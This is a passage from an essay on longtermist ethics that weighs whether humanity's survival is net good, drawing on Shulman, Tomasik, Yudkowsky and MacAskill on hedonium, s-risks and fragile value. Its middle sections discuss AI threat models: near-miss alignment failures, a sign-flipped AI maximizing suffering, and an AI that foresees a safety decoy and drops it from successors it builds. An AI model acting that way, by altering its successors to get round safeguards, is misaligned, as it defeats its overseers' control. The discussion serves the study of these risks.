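On a cosmic scale, the energy used to design a happy mind would hardly matter if the design had to be done only once. Suppose that designing a very happy mind takes a million times as much energy as running it for a year. Divided among a thousand copies, the design energy would be enough to run each copy for a thousand years, but divided among a trillion, it would be enough for only about 30 seconds.

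The difficulty of a design could still matter if people never finished it. Knutsson asks who is supposed to optimize the hardware, and whether the result has to be realistic or only physically possible. *H* and *D* could be equal at the physical limit while real altruists reached 1% of the limit for pleasure and sadists reached 50% of the limit for pain. A joule would then produce 50 times as much pain as pleasure, even though Shulman's claim was correct. The gap might not last, because altruists would have strong reasons to keep improving their designs. But it would last if hedonium were hard to recognize, because a designer who can't tell whether a machine is happy doesn't know how to improve it.

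### Whether complex goods use more energy

Shulman's argument is about pleasure and pain, so even if it succeeds, it doesn't show how much energy it would take to produce friendship or beauty. Chi finds it very plausible, "on first pass", that complex goods are much less energy-efficient than suffering. Chi's reason, given in parentheses, is that people commonly define complexity as computational complexity, which "translates directly to energy-efficiency".

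Computational complexity measures the resources a computation uses while it runs, such as the number of steps. More steps on the same hardware take more energy. But Yudkowsky's argument that value is complex is about the length of its description. When calebp questioned whether evils are simpler than goods, he also meant description length. He imagined writing one program in which two robots behave like friends and another in which they behave like enemies, and comparing their lengths.

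The length of a program doesn't determine how long it runs. A two-line program can count to 10³⁰, which would take about 30 trillion years at a billion steps per second. Another program might contain the text of a library, print the first word and stop. Something similar could be true of minds. A full account of what makes a friendship good might fill a library, but friends don't have to work through it to enjoy each other's company. As far as anyone knows, a human brain doesn't need many times more power for a good conversation than for a toothache.

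Chi's step works only if the complexity of a good life uses extra energy for as long as somebody is living it. That extra energy must also grow faster than the extra value it brings, and severe suffering must be possible without most of it.

Gloor's comment on Chi's post gives a reason to expect the first of these. He argues that a utopia with genuine relationships presumably "cannot be packed too tightly with sentient minds", whereas a dystopia can, because repetition, solitude and a total lack of freedom would not make it less bad. Some of these features might make it more horrifying.

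This seems right about the experience of a single person. Giving someone ten real friends takes more computing power than giving them ten convincing puppets. But the friends are people too, and their lives also have value. Suppose that running a mind takes 1 unit of energy, and that a tormented mind alone in a simulation needs another 0.1 for its surroundings. A community of 100 real people needs 100 units for the people and perhaps another 100 for a detailed shared world. Each good life then takes 2 units and each bad one 1.1, so a good life takes less than twice as much energy as a bad one. For it to take 40 times as much, the shared world would have to use 43 times as much energy as all the people in it.

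Happiness could take more resources to produce than suffering if people wanted more from reality than each other's company. One commenter on Shulman's post argued that if minds have goals for the outside world and know the truth about it, satisfying them takes as much work as arranging the world the way they want. For example, someone who wants to climb a real mountain needs a real mountain. Shulman and Bostrom are more optimistic. They suggest that friendship might reduce to ingredients such as loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared history, which engineers could reassemble "in a maximally efficient form". They also think virtual reality could provide close analogues of love, knowledge and achievement. Believers in complex value disagree about whether those analogues would count as the real thing, so people with different ideals should expect happiness to require different amounts of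 resources.

Repeating the same hour of agony would mainly save a dystopia the effort of designing different hours, rather than energy. A computer that runs the hour a million times uses a million times as much energy as it would for a single run. It could save energy by storing the result and playing it back, but it's doubtful that anyone would suffer during the playback.

It is also unclear whether genuine relationships keep minds far apart. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to think at least thousands of times faster than we do, and perhaps millions. At a million times our speed, two friends one light-second apart, a little less than the distance to the Moon, would each wait what felt like about 23 days for a reply to a message. They would have good reason to live close together, although the computing for their shared world would still need room.

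The extra energy needed to produce complex value also has to be weighed against the extra value it produces. If a year of friendship and discovery used 100 times as much energy as a year of agony, but was 100 times as good as the agony was bad, a unit of value would take the same energy to produce as a unit of disvalue.

Shulman and Bostrom ask how welfare scales with the size of a mind. If welfare grows more slowly than the resources a mind needs, huge numbers of tiny minds would use resources most efficiently, and if it grows faster, a few giant minds would be better. The first case would favour Chi's conclusion if tiny minds could be in agony but couldn't have friendships. Dolorium might then consist of creatures simpler than insects, while complex value required minds at least as complex as a person's.

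Such creatures may not be able to suffer as badly as people do. If the worst agony involves dread, memory and the knowledge that it won't stop, it needs an elaborate mind too, and much of the difference in the resources needed to produce happiness and suffering disappears. Chi accepts that the argument isn't meant for people who think the worst suffering is complex.

### When a 40 to 1 lead is enough

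Let *k* be the cost of a unit of value divided by the cost of a unit of disvalue. For Shulman's hedonist, *k* is *D*/*H*, which he expects to be 1. If future agents spend 40 times as much on value as on disvalue, which is Brauner and Grosse-Holz's ratio, they produce 40/*k* units of value for each unit of deliberate disvalue. Ignoring accidental harm, value and disvalue therefore cancel at *k* = 40. The table shows the net value for each unit of deliberate disvalue at this ratio and at DiGiovanni's ratio of 10 to 1.

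| *k* | Spending 40 to 1 | Spending 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +39 | +9 |
| 10 | +3 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 100 | −0.6 | −0.9 |

Shulman writes that his hedonists need only "a moderately higher" expected quantity of hedonium than of dolorium, and that even quite weak benevolence could provide it. That's true when *k* is about 1. At *k* = 30, benevolent spending would have to be more than 30 times malevolent spending.

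The spending ratio might also change with circumstances. A commenter called Hedonic Treader thought hedonium and dolorium would tend to appear together, because rivals could extort resources from powerful groups that wanted hedonium by threatening to make dolorium. Such threats would be useless if nobody cared about pleasure. Another reader asked whether threats of extreme pain would be more common than promises of extreme pleasure. Hedonic Treader also expected competition to favour agents who spent their energy on reproducing, so there might be little of either substance, and the formula with *H* and *D* might not determine the value of the future.

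Moral weight is separate from *k* but has a similar effect. Tomasik mentions 10 to 1 and 1,000 to 1 as ratios at which someone might trade happiness against suffering. If suffering has a weight of 10, putting 40 times as many resources into value as into disvalue is enough for value to outweigh disvalue only if *k* is below 4. With a weight of 1,000, value would have to take less than 1/25 of the resources that disvalue takes to produce. Knutsson warns that we can't separate the two factors by watching what people choose. A utilitarian who demands ten joules' worth of hedonium for every joule's worth of dolorium may care more about suffering, or may think pleasure is harder to produce.

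Since nobody knows *k*, the expected total also depends on whether the uncertainty is about the energy needed to produce value or the energy needed to produce disvalue. Suppose that 40 joules go to value and 1 to disvalue, and that each joule produces one unit, for a total of +39. Now suppose there is an even chance that value takes 1,000 times as much energy to produce. The 40 joules would then produce only 0.04 units, for a total of −0.96, and the average of the two cases is about +19. If there is instead an even chance that disvalue takes only a thousandth of the energy, the single joule would produce 1,000 units of disvalue, for a total of −960, and the average is about −460.

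In both examples *k* is equally likely to be 1 or 1,000. But if value takes more resources to produce than we had assumed, the good side can at worst shrink to nothing, while if suffering takes fewer, the bad side can grow as large as physics allows. Chi's argument from complexity mainly supports the view that value takes a lot of resources to produce. To get the second result, we would need evidence that future agents could produce suffering far more efficiently than we had assumed, and the complexity of friendship or beauty is not evidence of that.

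## Whether bad futures are easier to specify than good ones

Even if a good life takes no more energy than a bad one, bad futures could be more common because they are easier to specify, meaning that a shorter description identifies them. DiGiovanni thinks people who believe in complex value would, after careful reflection, value only "a messy, narrow space of possible futures". A civilization that didn't carefully pursue one of those futures would almost never reach one, so the value of survival depends on what kind of future it would reach instead.

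We can infer how likely a future is from the length of its description only if each yes-or-no detail is settled as if by a coin toss. Each detail in the description then takes one bit and halves the share of futures that fit, so a future that needs 20 such details to be right comes up about once in a million tries. This arithmetic doesn't apply when agents are trying to reach a particular future, or cause it while pursuing something else.

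### What pleasure and pain have in common

A universe without consciousness contains neither pleasure nor pain, so whatever makes consciousness hard to specify makes both of them hard to specify. Suppose it takes 100 bits to specify a conscious subject, 10 more to put it in pain or to make it happy, and another 20 to add friendship, knowledge and the other things a pluralist wants. Pain and simple happiness then take 110 bits each, and complex value takes 130.

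With these invented figures, an undirected process would produce pain about a million times as often as complex value, and exactly as often as simple happiness. The 100 bits for consciousness don't affect either comparison, but they mean that the process would produce feelings of any kind only about once in 10³³ tries. Nearly all futures would contain no feelings and be worth about as much as extinction. Disvalue can therefore be far simpler than value and still be extremely rare.

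The remaining asymmetry comes entirely from the last 20 bits, which matter only to someone who thinks happiness isn't enough without the other goods. For a hedonist, there is no asymmetry. One forum commenter argued that accidents are more likely to produce strong suffering than something we would value highly, because more arrangements of matter amount to strong suffering. That follows if highly valuable things have to include the other goods. Applying the same conclusion to happiness alone would require a separate reason to think that more arrangements produce pain than pleasure.

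Pain might be simpler to specify because it needs only a rudimentary mind, whereas friendship needs something like a person. If a rudimentary mind took only 40 bits, pain would take 50 and complex value would still take 130. But the same mind could presumably feel simple pleasure, so this widens the gap between bad and good futures only for pluralists.

The bits needed to specify consciousness stop mattering once conscious beings exist for some other reason. Humans already exist, and they might create digital workers because the workers are useful, or spread wildlife because they love nature. Then the only open question is how those beings feel. Accidental suffering is a serious worry because agents may have other reasons to create minds, and we can't infer how strong those reasons will be from the length of a description.

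### Whether the worst suffering is complex

Some people think the worst suffering is complex too. Physical pain seems much worse for someone who is isolated, humiliated or without hope, so perhaps extreme disvalue requires several conditions, just as extreme value does. DiGiovanni answers that these conditions make pain worse but aren't needed for it to be seriously bad.

Both sides could be right about different amounts of disvalue. Suppose that pain alone is worth −60, pain with isolation −80, and pain with isolation and hopelessness −100, while pleasure alone is worth +10, pleasure with friendship +50, and pleasure with friendship and achievement +100. Each extreme requires all three of its components, but pain alone accounts for 60% of the worst outcome's disvalue, while pleasure alone accounts for only 10% of the best outcome's value. Calling suffering simple and value complex is a slightly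 misleading way to describe this difference, because both have the same number of components.

Someone who believes in complex suffering could therefore reply that pain alone is closer to −10, because dread and helplessness cause most of the harm. DiGiovanni concedes in a footnote that Hurka's comparison of a pleasure world with a pain world "slightly stacks the deck", since Hurka calls the pleasure mindless but not the pain. Pain that nobody can remember, dread or think about may seem less terrible. Still, DiGiovanni thinks many people share the intuition that mindless pain can be intensely bad. The example of a newborn baby in agony supports his view, because the baby can't feel humiliated or despair about the future, yet hardly anyone would call its agony a minor evil.

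The features that make suffering worse may also be easier to add than those that make happiness better. A mind that wants company can be isolated just by leaving it alone, while giving it a friend requires another mind and a chance for the two to get to know each other. Hopelessness can also come from neglect, though humiliation usually requires someone to inflict it. These examples assume a mind with the relevant wishes, since one that never wanted company wouldn't be lonely. But where minds like ours exist, severe and complicated suffering might take little more to produce, even if a full description of it would be long.

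### Net negative, very bad and worst possible

How plausible it is that bad futures are easier to specify than good ones depends on how bad they have to be. Suppose the best achievable future is worth +100 and a universe without conscious life is worth 0. A future is net negative if it is worth less than 0, and counts here as very bad if it is worth −10 or less. In the worst possible future, nearly all resources go into producing as much suffering as they can, which on a symmetric view might be worth −100.

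For anyone who places some value on simple happiness, a net negative future is no easier to specify than a net positive one. A future containing one mouse in pain and nothing else of value is net negative, and replacing that mouse with a contented one makes the future net positive. Bad futures are easier to specify only for people who value nothing except the full combination of goods, because any suffering makes a future without that combination negative, though even for them a universe with one suffering mouse is worth practically zero.

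The asymmetry is most plausible for very bad futures. Such a future needs an enormous number of conscious beings, severe suffering among many of them, and too little happiness or other good to make up for it. For a pluralist, a very good future also needs an enormous number of conscious beings, but more things have to go right for them. So very bad futures are easier to specify than very good ones if pain is terrible by itself and pleasure alone isn't worth much. Even very bad futures aren't easy to specify, though, because something has to create all those beings and leave them to suffer.

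A worst possible future may also have a short description, such as "as much pain as possible", though the description is longer if the worst suffering is complex. But very few processes would lead to such a future. DiGiovanni's guide calls s-risks incidental if the suffering is a by-product, agential if somebody intends it, and natural if it arises without any agent's involvement. Incidental suffering might make a future very bad, but minds that suffer as a by-product of their work have to spend most of their energy working, so they can't come close to the physical maximum of suffering. Only agents aiming at suffering would be likely to bring about the worst possible future.

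A similar point came up in a discussion of Gloor's work on "downside-focused" values, which in practice prioritize preventing bad outcomes. When a reader asked how probable the various outcomes were, the respondent said that, at the extremes, good outcomes seem much more likely than bad ones, because a future civilization would want to bring about the good ones, whereas the very bad ones require things to go wrong in very specific ways. For moderately good and moderately bad futures, the respondent considered most opinions defensible, including that the two are about equally likely.

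In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) calls an AI a hyperexistential risk if it would lead to something worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He argues that most simple goals would lead a powerful AI to rearrange the universe in a way that merely kills us. A fate worse than death is a "much smaller target", he says, because the AI has to single out particular states that we consider terrible. He hedges, adding "we sure hope so" when he describes these catastrophes as narrow special cases. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, likewise treats both human extinction and takeover by misaligned AI as futures of roughly zero value.

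These judgments fit agents with orthogonal preferences, provided those agents don't need many sentient tools. Yudkowsky's point about small targets is about what an AI aims at, so it doesn't rule out suffering as a by-product.

Some writers who want more work on preventing suffering also describe the worst outcomes as unusual. The Foundational Research Institute's *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) suggests that avoiding very bad outcomes might be much easier than getting everything right. *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* compares the two tasks to shooting at a range, where hitting the centre of the target is much harder than not killing the people next to you. It describes s-risks as "a bunch of outlier scenarios" and gives a guess of 0.1% to 10% for their probability up to shortly after the arrival of superintelligence.

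The comparison to shooting is hard to reconcile with the idea that most futures short of the ideal are very bad. If they were, avoiding very bad futures would be nearly as hard as reaching the ideal. Both views could still be right, because shooters rarely hit bystanders partly because they take care not to, and a civilization that took no such care might do worse. Without that explanation, anyone who accepts the comparison should expect a typical future that falls short of the ideal to be mildly bad, neutral or even fairly good.

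Some invented numbers show how the three kinds of bad future could contribute to the expected value of survival.

| Future | Value | Probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly net negative | −0.001 | 50% | −0.0005 |
| Very bad | −10 | 2% | −0.2 |
| Worst possible | −100 | 0.01% | −0.01 |

The most common bad future contributes little to the expected value because it is so close to neutral, and very bad futures contribute 20 times as much as the worst possible ones. But if the worst possible future had a probability of 0.5%, it would contribute −0.5, more than the other two combined. Even if it is a narrow target, we can't ignore it unless we also know that nothing pushes future agents towards it.

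### Near misses

A failed attempt to make a good future might cause great suffering. Tomasik discusses this risk in an essay about slightly misaligned AI on his website Reducing Suffering. AI alignment is the effort to give an AI the goals that humans want it to have, and a "near miss" is an attempt that gets those goals almost right. Tomasik finds it plausible that many near misses would produce much more suffering than an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips. An AI with alien goals would create minds only as tools, whereas an AI with nearly human goals may aim to create vast numbers of them. If it is wrong about how to treat those minds, vast numbers will suffer.

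In one of his examples, people ask a powerful AI to create as many happy creatures as possible. Its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it fills the galaxies with creatures that suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. In the bit-counting example, the AI's makers have supplied the 100 bits for consciousness themselves, because they wanted conscious beings and got them.

Most mistakes in specifying an AI's goals wouldn't cause great suffering. Suppose its makers want it to create many minds that are conscious and happy, with real friends and varied lives. If the AI gets consciousness wrong, it fills the universe with machines that feel nothing. If it gets friendship or variety wrong, the minds are happy but lack real friends or varied lives. Only a mistake about happiness is likely to cause great suffering, and even that could produce minds that are merely bored or a little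 less cheerful than intended.

Tomasik's other example leads to the worst possible future. Let *V* be a perfect mathematical description of what humanity values, so that better futures get higher scores. We tell an AI to maximize *V*, but a stray particle flips a sign in its memory and it maximizes −*V* instead. It then spreads whatever we would consider worst through every galaxy it can reach. Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would fix errors caused by stray particles, and independent teams could check for human mistakes.

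He also gives a real case in which an almost correct message did harm that gibberish would not have done. In 2016, an aide in Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign asked the technical staff about a suspicious email to the campaign's chairman, John Podesta. A staff member replied that it was "legitimate", and later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". Hackers got into Podesta's account as a result.

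Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that random drift rarely produces preferences opposed to ours, but this doesn't apply to near misses, which aren't random. Suppose an agent cares equally about ten things, agrees with us about nine and has the opposite preference about the tenth. The cosine of the angle between its preferences and ours is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, so they are similar overall. If the tenth thing is suffering, the agent might still create an enormous amount of it.

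Near misses also happen among humans. Some Buddhists release captive animals to gain merit, and the custom has become a business. According to an article that Tomasik cites, some organizations order birds in bulk for release, and hunters wait nearby to catch them again. Hunters wouldn't trap these birds for release if nobody cared about animals. Tomasik presumes that concern for animals nevertheless reduces more suffering than it causes today. He also expects similarities between human brains to prevent the very worst changes in human values, a protection that an AI might lack.

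### How likely and how harmful near misses are

Tomasik says it isn't obvious that near misses carry a greater total risk of suffering than AIs with alien goals, or than AIs that do exactly what humans want. An AI that makes depressed minds by mistake might know enough about human values never to let anyone burn or be eaten alive, whereas a paperclip maximizer would have no reason to avoid simulating those deaths if doing so were useful. Some near misses might also misunderstand sentience so badly that they created few sentient beings. He thinks sign errors and similar but more realistic mistakes could be destructive enough to outweigh these points despite being improbable, but says he doesn't know enough "to have firm opinions yet".

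The harm from a near miss also depends on which minds the AI's makers cared about. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so Tomasik estimates that simulating 28 cows might take as much computation as simulating one human. If a cow's suffering matters more than 1/28 as much as a human's, a botched attempt to fill the universe with happy cows would be worse than a botched attempt with humans. Caring about more kinds of minds could therefore make this kind of failure worse.

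Tomasik describes the risk of near misses as a curve. With no alignment work, the risk is about zero because an AI's goals have nothing to do with ours. As alignment work improves, the risk rises to a peak, then falls to zero when the work is perfect. Whether more work raises or lowers the risk therefore depends on which side of the peak we are on.

In an online discussion of this problem, one participant compared building an AI to throwing a dart at a board where the bullseye is very good, other parts are very bad, and missing the board scores zero. The participant expected developers to hit the board easily, because everyone who builds an AI wants it to do something like what they ask, and thought better aim would bring them closer to the bullseye. This assumed a particular design of AI, and the participant allowed that other designs might end up with random goals. Another participant doubted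 that better aim would reduce the danger, since an AI with more of our values might also want to create more sentient beings.

Near misses don't have to involve a technical mistake either. Another commenter worried that powerful people would align an AI with themselves and use it to dominate everyone else forever. The AI would do exactly what its owners intended, but to the people under their rule it would be a near miss worse than death.

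### Whether bad outcomes inherit the complexity of good ones

If the worst outcome for us is the one that minimizes *V*, a full description of it could be as long as *V* itself. Disvalue can still be simple relative to *V*, because something complex in itself can be very simple to describe once we have something else. For example, once we have written down a random number with a billion digits, we only need to add a minus sign to get its negative. In the same way, −*V* may be very long, but it takes only one more symbol once we have *V*.

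Bad outcomes can be as complex as good ones without being any harder to reach, because the people who wanted the good outcome have already specified it. This claim differs from simple disvalue and is true even if pain and pleasure are equally complex. Changing one symbol turns *V* into −*V*, and the reverse change is just as small, but hardly anyone would start by building an AI to maximize −*V*.

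However, a sign error could produce a terrible future even if *V* were simple. An AI instructed only to minimize suffering would need to represent conscious subjects and how much they suffer, but not friendship or beauty. Flipping the sign of its goal would still produce a universe of agony. If disvalue is simple, even people with very simple goals could come close to the worst possible future.

The depressed minds in Tomasik's other example would support simple disvalue more directly if small errors in designing a happy mind usually made it suffer, but he doesn't claim to know how often they would. Human brains vary in many small ways without making most people miserable, which suggests that a mind can be happy even if its design is somewhat imprecise. But evolution has had a long time to make our brains tolerate that variation, which a newly designed mind wouldn't have had.

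Yudkowsky suggests that the makers of early powerful AIs could avoid the problem by never giving them a full description of human values, especially of things worse than death. An AI trained on labelled examples could learn the same "bad" label for death and for anything worse, so flipping the sign of its goals would not direct it towards torture in particular. He also considers adding a decoy to the AI's goals, a harmless event that it rates as the worst possible outcome, such as the creation of a piece of paper with a certain meaningless code on it. If the sign flipped, the AI would fill the universe with these pieces of paper. The simple version of this decoy fails because the AI could predict that its rating of the event was the only likely cause of the event, and would leave that rating out of any successor it built.

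One reader on Arbital, which hosted Yudkowsky's page, found it hard to imagine learning what people value without also learning what they disvalue "in equal supply". To learn that someone values being free of pain, we have to compare that state with being in pain. If this is right, any agent that knows enough to create good futures on purpose also knows enough to create bad ones, and only its motives keep it from doing so. Another reader pointed out that an AI that couldn't tell death from worse fates would be indifferent between them if it had to choose.

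How much these risks matter depends on how much the attempt could gain. Tomasik supposes that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could. If that default amount is one unit, someone who only wants to minimize suffering can remove one unit by succeeding, but adds about a million if the sign flips. The attempt then does more harm than good in expectation if the chance of a flip is above roughly one in a million. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and has no settled view about whether concern for suffering is harmful on balance. On a symmetric view, where the best future is as good as the worst is bad, the attempt is worthwhile whenever success is more likely than a reversal.

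Reversals could still lower the expected value of survival on a symmetric view. In the earlier model, 40% of resources went to creating value and 1% to creating disvalue. If one-fortieth of the resources meant for value produced an equal amount of disvalue instead, reversals would add as much disvalue as the deliberate cruelty in the model. If only one-millionth did, reversals would hardly change the total.

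## Whether a civilization would reach a rare good future on purpose

Near misses and reversals happen only to people who are trying to make the future good. How often such people would succeed depends partly on how many futures count as success. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that very few do. They define a best feasible future as one at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of the ways things could go, and give it a value of 1, with extinction again at 0. A future is "mostly great" if its value is above 0.5, which means that getting it for certain is better than a 50/50 gamble between a best feasible future and extinction.

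Many futures that sound wonderful might fail this test. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live in freedom and peace, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a forum summary of the essay, compares a guarantee of this utopia with a gamble that has a one-in-ten chance of the best possible future and otherwise ends in extinction within a few centuries. Moorhouse and MacAskill intuitively strongly favour the guarantee, but they conclude that this intuition is mistaken. If they are right, common-sense utopia is worth less than 0.1, which is still much better than extinction.

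(A commenter on the summary pointed out that extinction has no single value, since a population could die out in agony or over a million pleasant years. One of the authors agreed that they should at least have said "near-term extinction".)

### How an abundant future could lose most of its value

A rich and free society could make enormous moral mistakes without noticing. Suppose the total view is correct and people settle only a few star systems. Even if everyone there lives extremely well, they miss nearly all the value that a larger population would have added. If a critical-level view is correct instead, it could be a mistake to fill the galaxies with people who are only moderately happy.

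People could also be wrong about wellbeing. They might fill the universe with blissful machines that have no autonomy and never grow, which would waste almost everything if a good life also needs knowledge and friendship. Or they might live rich, striving lives when conscious experience is all that matters, and waste resources that could have supported far more bliss. Moorhouse and MacAskill also note that a society might ban the most valuable goods, as most countries now ban recreational drugs, or let whoever arrives first claim whole galaxies. It might create nearly identical lives when diversity matters, use up its resources too early, or fix its values before thinking them through. Many of these choices have no safe option, because what one reasonable view recommends is a disaster on another.

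Most of these mistakes leave good things out of the future without adding anything bad. A society that never leaves the solar system, for example, misses a vast amount of happiness but doesn't make anyone suffer. A few of the mistakes could add something bad. Owners might treat digital minds like any other software, and a liberal society might tolerate severe suffering out of respect for autonomy. On a critical-level view, a huge number of happy but very short lives could have negative value, because each life would fall below the critical level. DiGiovanni's argument depends on harmful mistakes being common, and we can't tell how common they are from the length of the list.

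Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that many moral views see the present world as a catastrophe. Opponents of abortion see more than 70 million abortions a year, socialists see extreme inequality, and most religions hold that most people follow the wrong faith. Moorhouse and MacAskill claim only that the world has lost much of its potential value on these views, not that it is worse than nothing. Their example of farmed animals is more worrying for anyone who hopes that survival is good, because they think the suffering of these animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing so far.

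### Value as a product

One mistake can do this much damage if the factors that make a future good multiply instead of adding up. If a future scores 0.8 out of 1 on each of ten factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, the average is 0.8 but the product is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. A single very low score is even worse. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, five factors score between 0.87 and 0.99 and a sixth scores 0.03. The average is 0.78 and the product is 0.021.

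They also consider a model where each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The factors' expected average is 0.5 however many there are, but their expected product halves with each extra factor. With five factors, the expected product is about 0.03, three quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034, and only one in a thousand is worth more than about 0.48.

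If every factor is between 0 and 1, the product can't be negative, so the model can describe futures that waste their potential but not futures full of suffering. Modeling those requires a factor that can be negative. On the total view, for example, value is the number of beings multiplied by their average wellbeing. If that average is negative and stays the same, a larger civilization is proportionally worse.

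The result also depends on the assumption that the five factors are independent. If they always had the same score as each other, the expected product would be 1/6, or about 0.17, more than five times as high as before, even though each factor would still average 0.5. Wiser institutions might make the scores more alike, because people who think carefully about one moral question may think carefully about the others.

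One commenter on the forum summary argued that if value is extremely fragile, we can do little about it, because people would still get many other factors wrong after any improvement. Raising the future from a ten-billionth of the optimum to a billionth is a tenfold gain, but a tiny one compared with the gain from protecting a civilization that was going to get everything right. MacAskill replied that this holds for a hundred factors but perhaps not for five. If value is the product of the factors and each is at 0.5, raising one to 1 increases the product from about 0.03 to 0.06 with five factors, but by less than 10⁻³⁰ with a hundred.

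The commenter's point also applies to the expected value of survival. If there is a 1% chance that people would get every factor right, that chance contributes 0.01 to the expected value, far more than all the futures in which people handle a hundred factors badly. The expected value could therefore come almost entirely from a scenario we consider unlikely.

### Fussy and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view fussy if, by its standards, a mostly great future would be very unlikely, say below 1%, in a world where humanity survives but people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcome. The more likely a mostly great future would be in that world, the more easygoing the view is. They only consider views that can rank any two uncertain prospects and put numbers on them, which excludes the view that some futures can't be compared.

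On a linear view with no upper limit, such as the total view, twice the resources can produce twice the value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the feasible value. The resources would also have to go to almost exactly the right use. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a few uses to produce far more value per unit of resources than nearly all the others. In a survey that offers some support for this, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey is weak evidence about minds nobody has built yet, and they also note that the worst experiences seem far worse than most.

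Linear views are therefore fussy, but they can still count a tiny fraction of the maximum as an immense amount of good. On these views, a Milky Way full of flourishing people is vastly better than extinction, even though it rounds to 0% of the best feasible future. Fussiness alone therefore doesn't make the average future negative. If 95% of futures were worth 0.05 and the other 5% were worth 1, nearly all of them would fall far short of the best, but survival would still be worth about +0.1 on average.

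Another commenter asked whether much of the value might lie beyond the 99.99th percentile. If a one-in-a-million future were a million times as good as a best feasible one, it would add as much expected value as a guaranteed best feasible future. An equally extreme bad future would subtract as much.

Linear views also rate a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, above a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Many people reject this ranking. We could avoid it by putting an upper bound on value, but a bound on the value of everything probably wouldn't help. The universe is probably so large that it contains a vast number of other civilizations, so humanity can move the total only a tiny distance along the curve, and over that distance the curve is almost straight. The view is then linear in practice, and therefore fussy. To be easygoing, a view needs a fairly low bound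 on the difference that humanity makes.

### Bounding the good but not the bad

Bounded views also differ in how they combine goods and bads. A joint view subtracts the bads from the goods and applies the bound to the result. A separate view puts one bound on the goods and another (or none) on the bads, then adds the results.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose *x* star systems full of good things are worth *x*/(1 + *x*), so one system gets half of the maximum value and a million get nearly all of it. Suppose also that humanity settles 10²² systems, roughly the number of stars within reach, and that all of them are ideal except a few, which are as bad as the others are good.

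| Bad systems | Linear view | Joint, bounded | Separate, both bounded | Separate, only goods bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | almost 1 | almost 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 million | almost 1 | almost 1 | just above 0 | −999,999 |

If value and disvalue are both bounded, one bad system in 10²² is enough to stop the future from being mostly great. That is the same proportion as spending four millionths of a cent on bad things out of $400 trillion of wealth. Under this formula, the future's value is still positive as long as good systems outnumber bad ones.

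In the last column, by contrast, more happiness adds almost nothing once the goods are near their maximum, while every additional bad system counts in full. A large civilization then has to eliminate nearly all severe suffering to be better than extinction, however happy most of its members are. This leads to DiGiovanni's pessimistic conclusion without assuming that value is complex, so even someone who thinks pleasure is exactly as simple as pain could reach it.

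Moorhouse and MacAskill think that separate views without a meaningful lower bound may be the least implausible bounded views. With a lower bound, once a world was bad enough, any amount of further suffering could be worth adding for a small amount of good. They find that totally wrong. It also seems natural to say that a dystopia twice as large is twice as bad.

Joint views are the easygoing ones, but Moorhouse and MacAskill raise several problems for them. If a million galaxies of goods exactly cancel the bads elsewhere, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star turns a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. Any view about the difference humanity makes can also prefer one option to another that offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value. And if a joint view has no lower bound, or a very low one, it may favour extinction. If the worst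 future is worth −10,000 and the best is worth 1, a one-in-10,000 chance of the worst cancels a near-certainty of the best. (A person with this view might still want humanity to survive if aliens would otherwise settle our part of space and probably do worse.)

A commenter proposed multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population size that levels off, except in worlds where average wellbeing is negative. One more happy galaxy would then add little value to a huge population, so the jump would disappear. An author replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng first proposed the simplest view of this kind, and that the commenter's version would probably give near-term extinction a very positive expected value. The commenter agreed that this was an important weakness and still preferred the total view.

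### Uncertainty about which view is right

Someone who finds several of these views plausible needs a common scale to compare them. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who gives equal credence to a linear view, a view with bounds on both sides, and a joint view with only an upper bound. They first set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on all three views. The worst feasible future is worth −1 on the first two and −10,000 on the third, so its average value is about −3,334. Anyone who uses this scale should prefer extinction if the worst future has even a one-in-3,000 chance.

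Moorhouse and MacAskill reject that scale because it makes the weight of each view depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. In choices with effects of a known size, the discovery would have cut the linear view's weight on this scale to less than a billionth of what it was, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find absurd.

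Alternatively, we can assume that the linear view and the view with only an upper bound agree about how bad suffering is. The worst future is then worth −10,000 on both views. Because the linear view in the example is symmetric, it values the best future at +10,000. The averages become about +3,334 for the best feasible future and −6,667 for the worst, so a gamble between the two is better than extinction if the best is more than twice as likely as the worst.

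The choice of scale can therefore reverse the sign of survival's expected value. For example, a prospect with a 70% chance of the best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future is worth about −333 on the first scale and +1,667 on the second. Moorhouse and MacAskill lean towards scales that give the linear view more influence over the good side, but they don't want to draw strong conclusions.

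In a note to the series, MacAskill tentatively estimates that, allowing for moral uncertainty, bads should get about 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods. In the earlier model with invented numbers, 40% of resources went to creating value, and deliberate and accidental disvalue together came to 0.06. With a weight of 4, the disvalue becomes 0.24, and survival is good only if more than 60% of the intended value counts. With a weight of 10, it becomes 0.6, and survival is bad even if all of the intended value counts. MacAskill expects people to create bads less often than they miss opportunities to create goods. That may be true, but a missed opportunity counts as zero when we compare survival with extinction, so we have to weigh the bads against the goods that people actually create.

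### Hitting a small target on purpose

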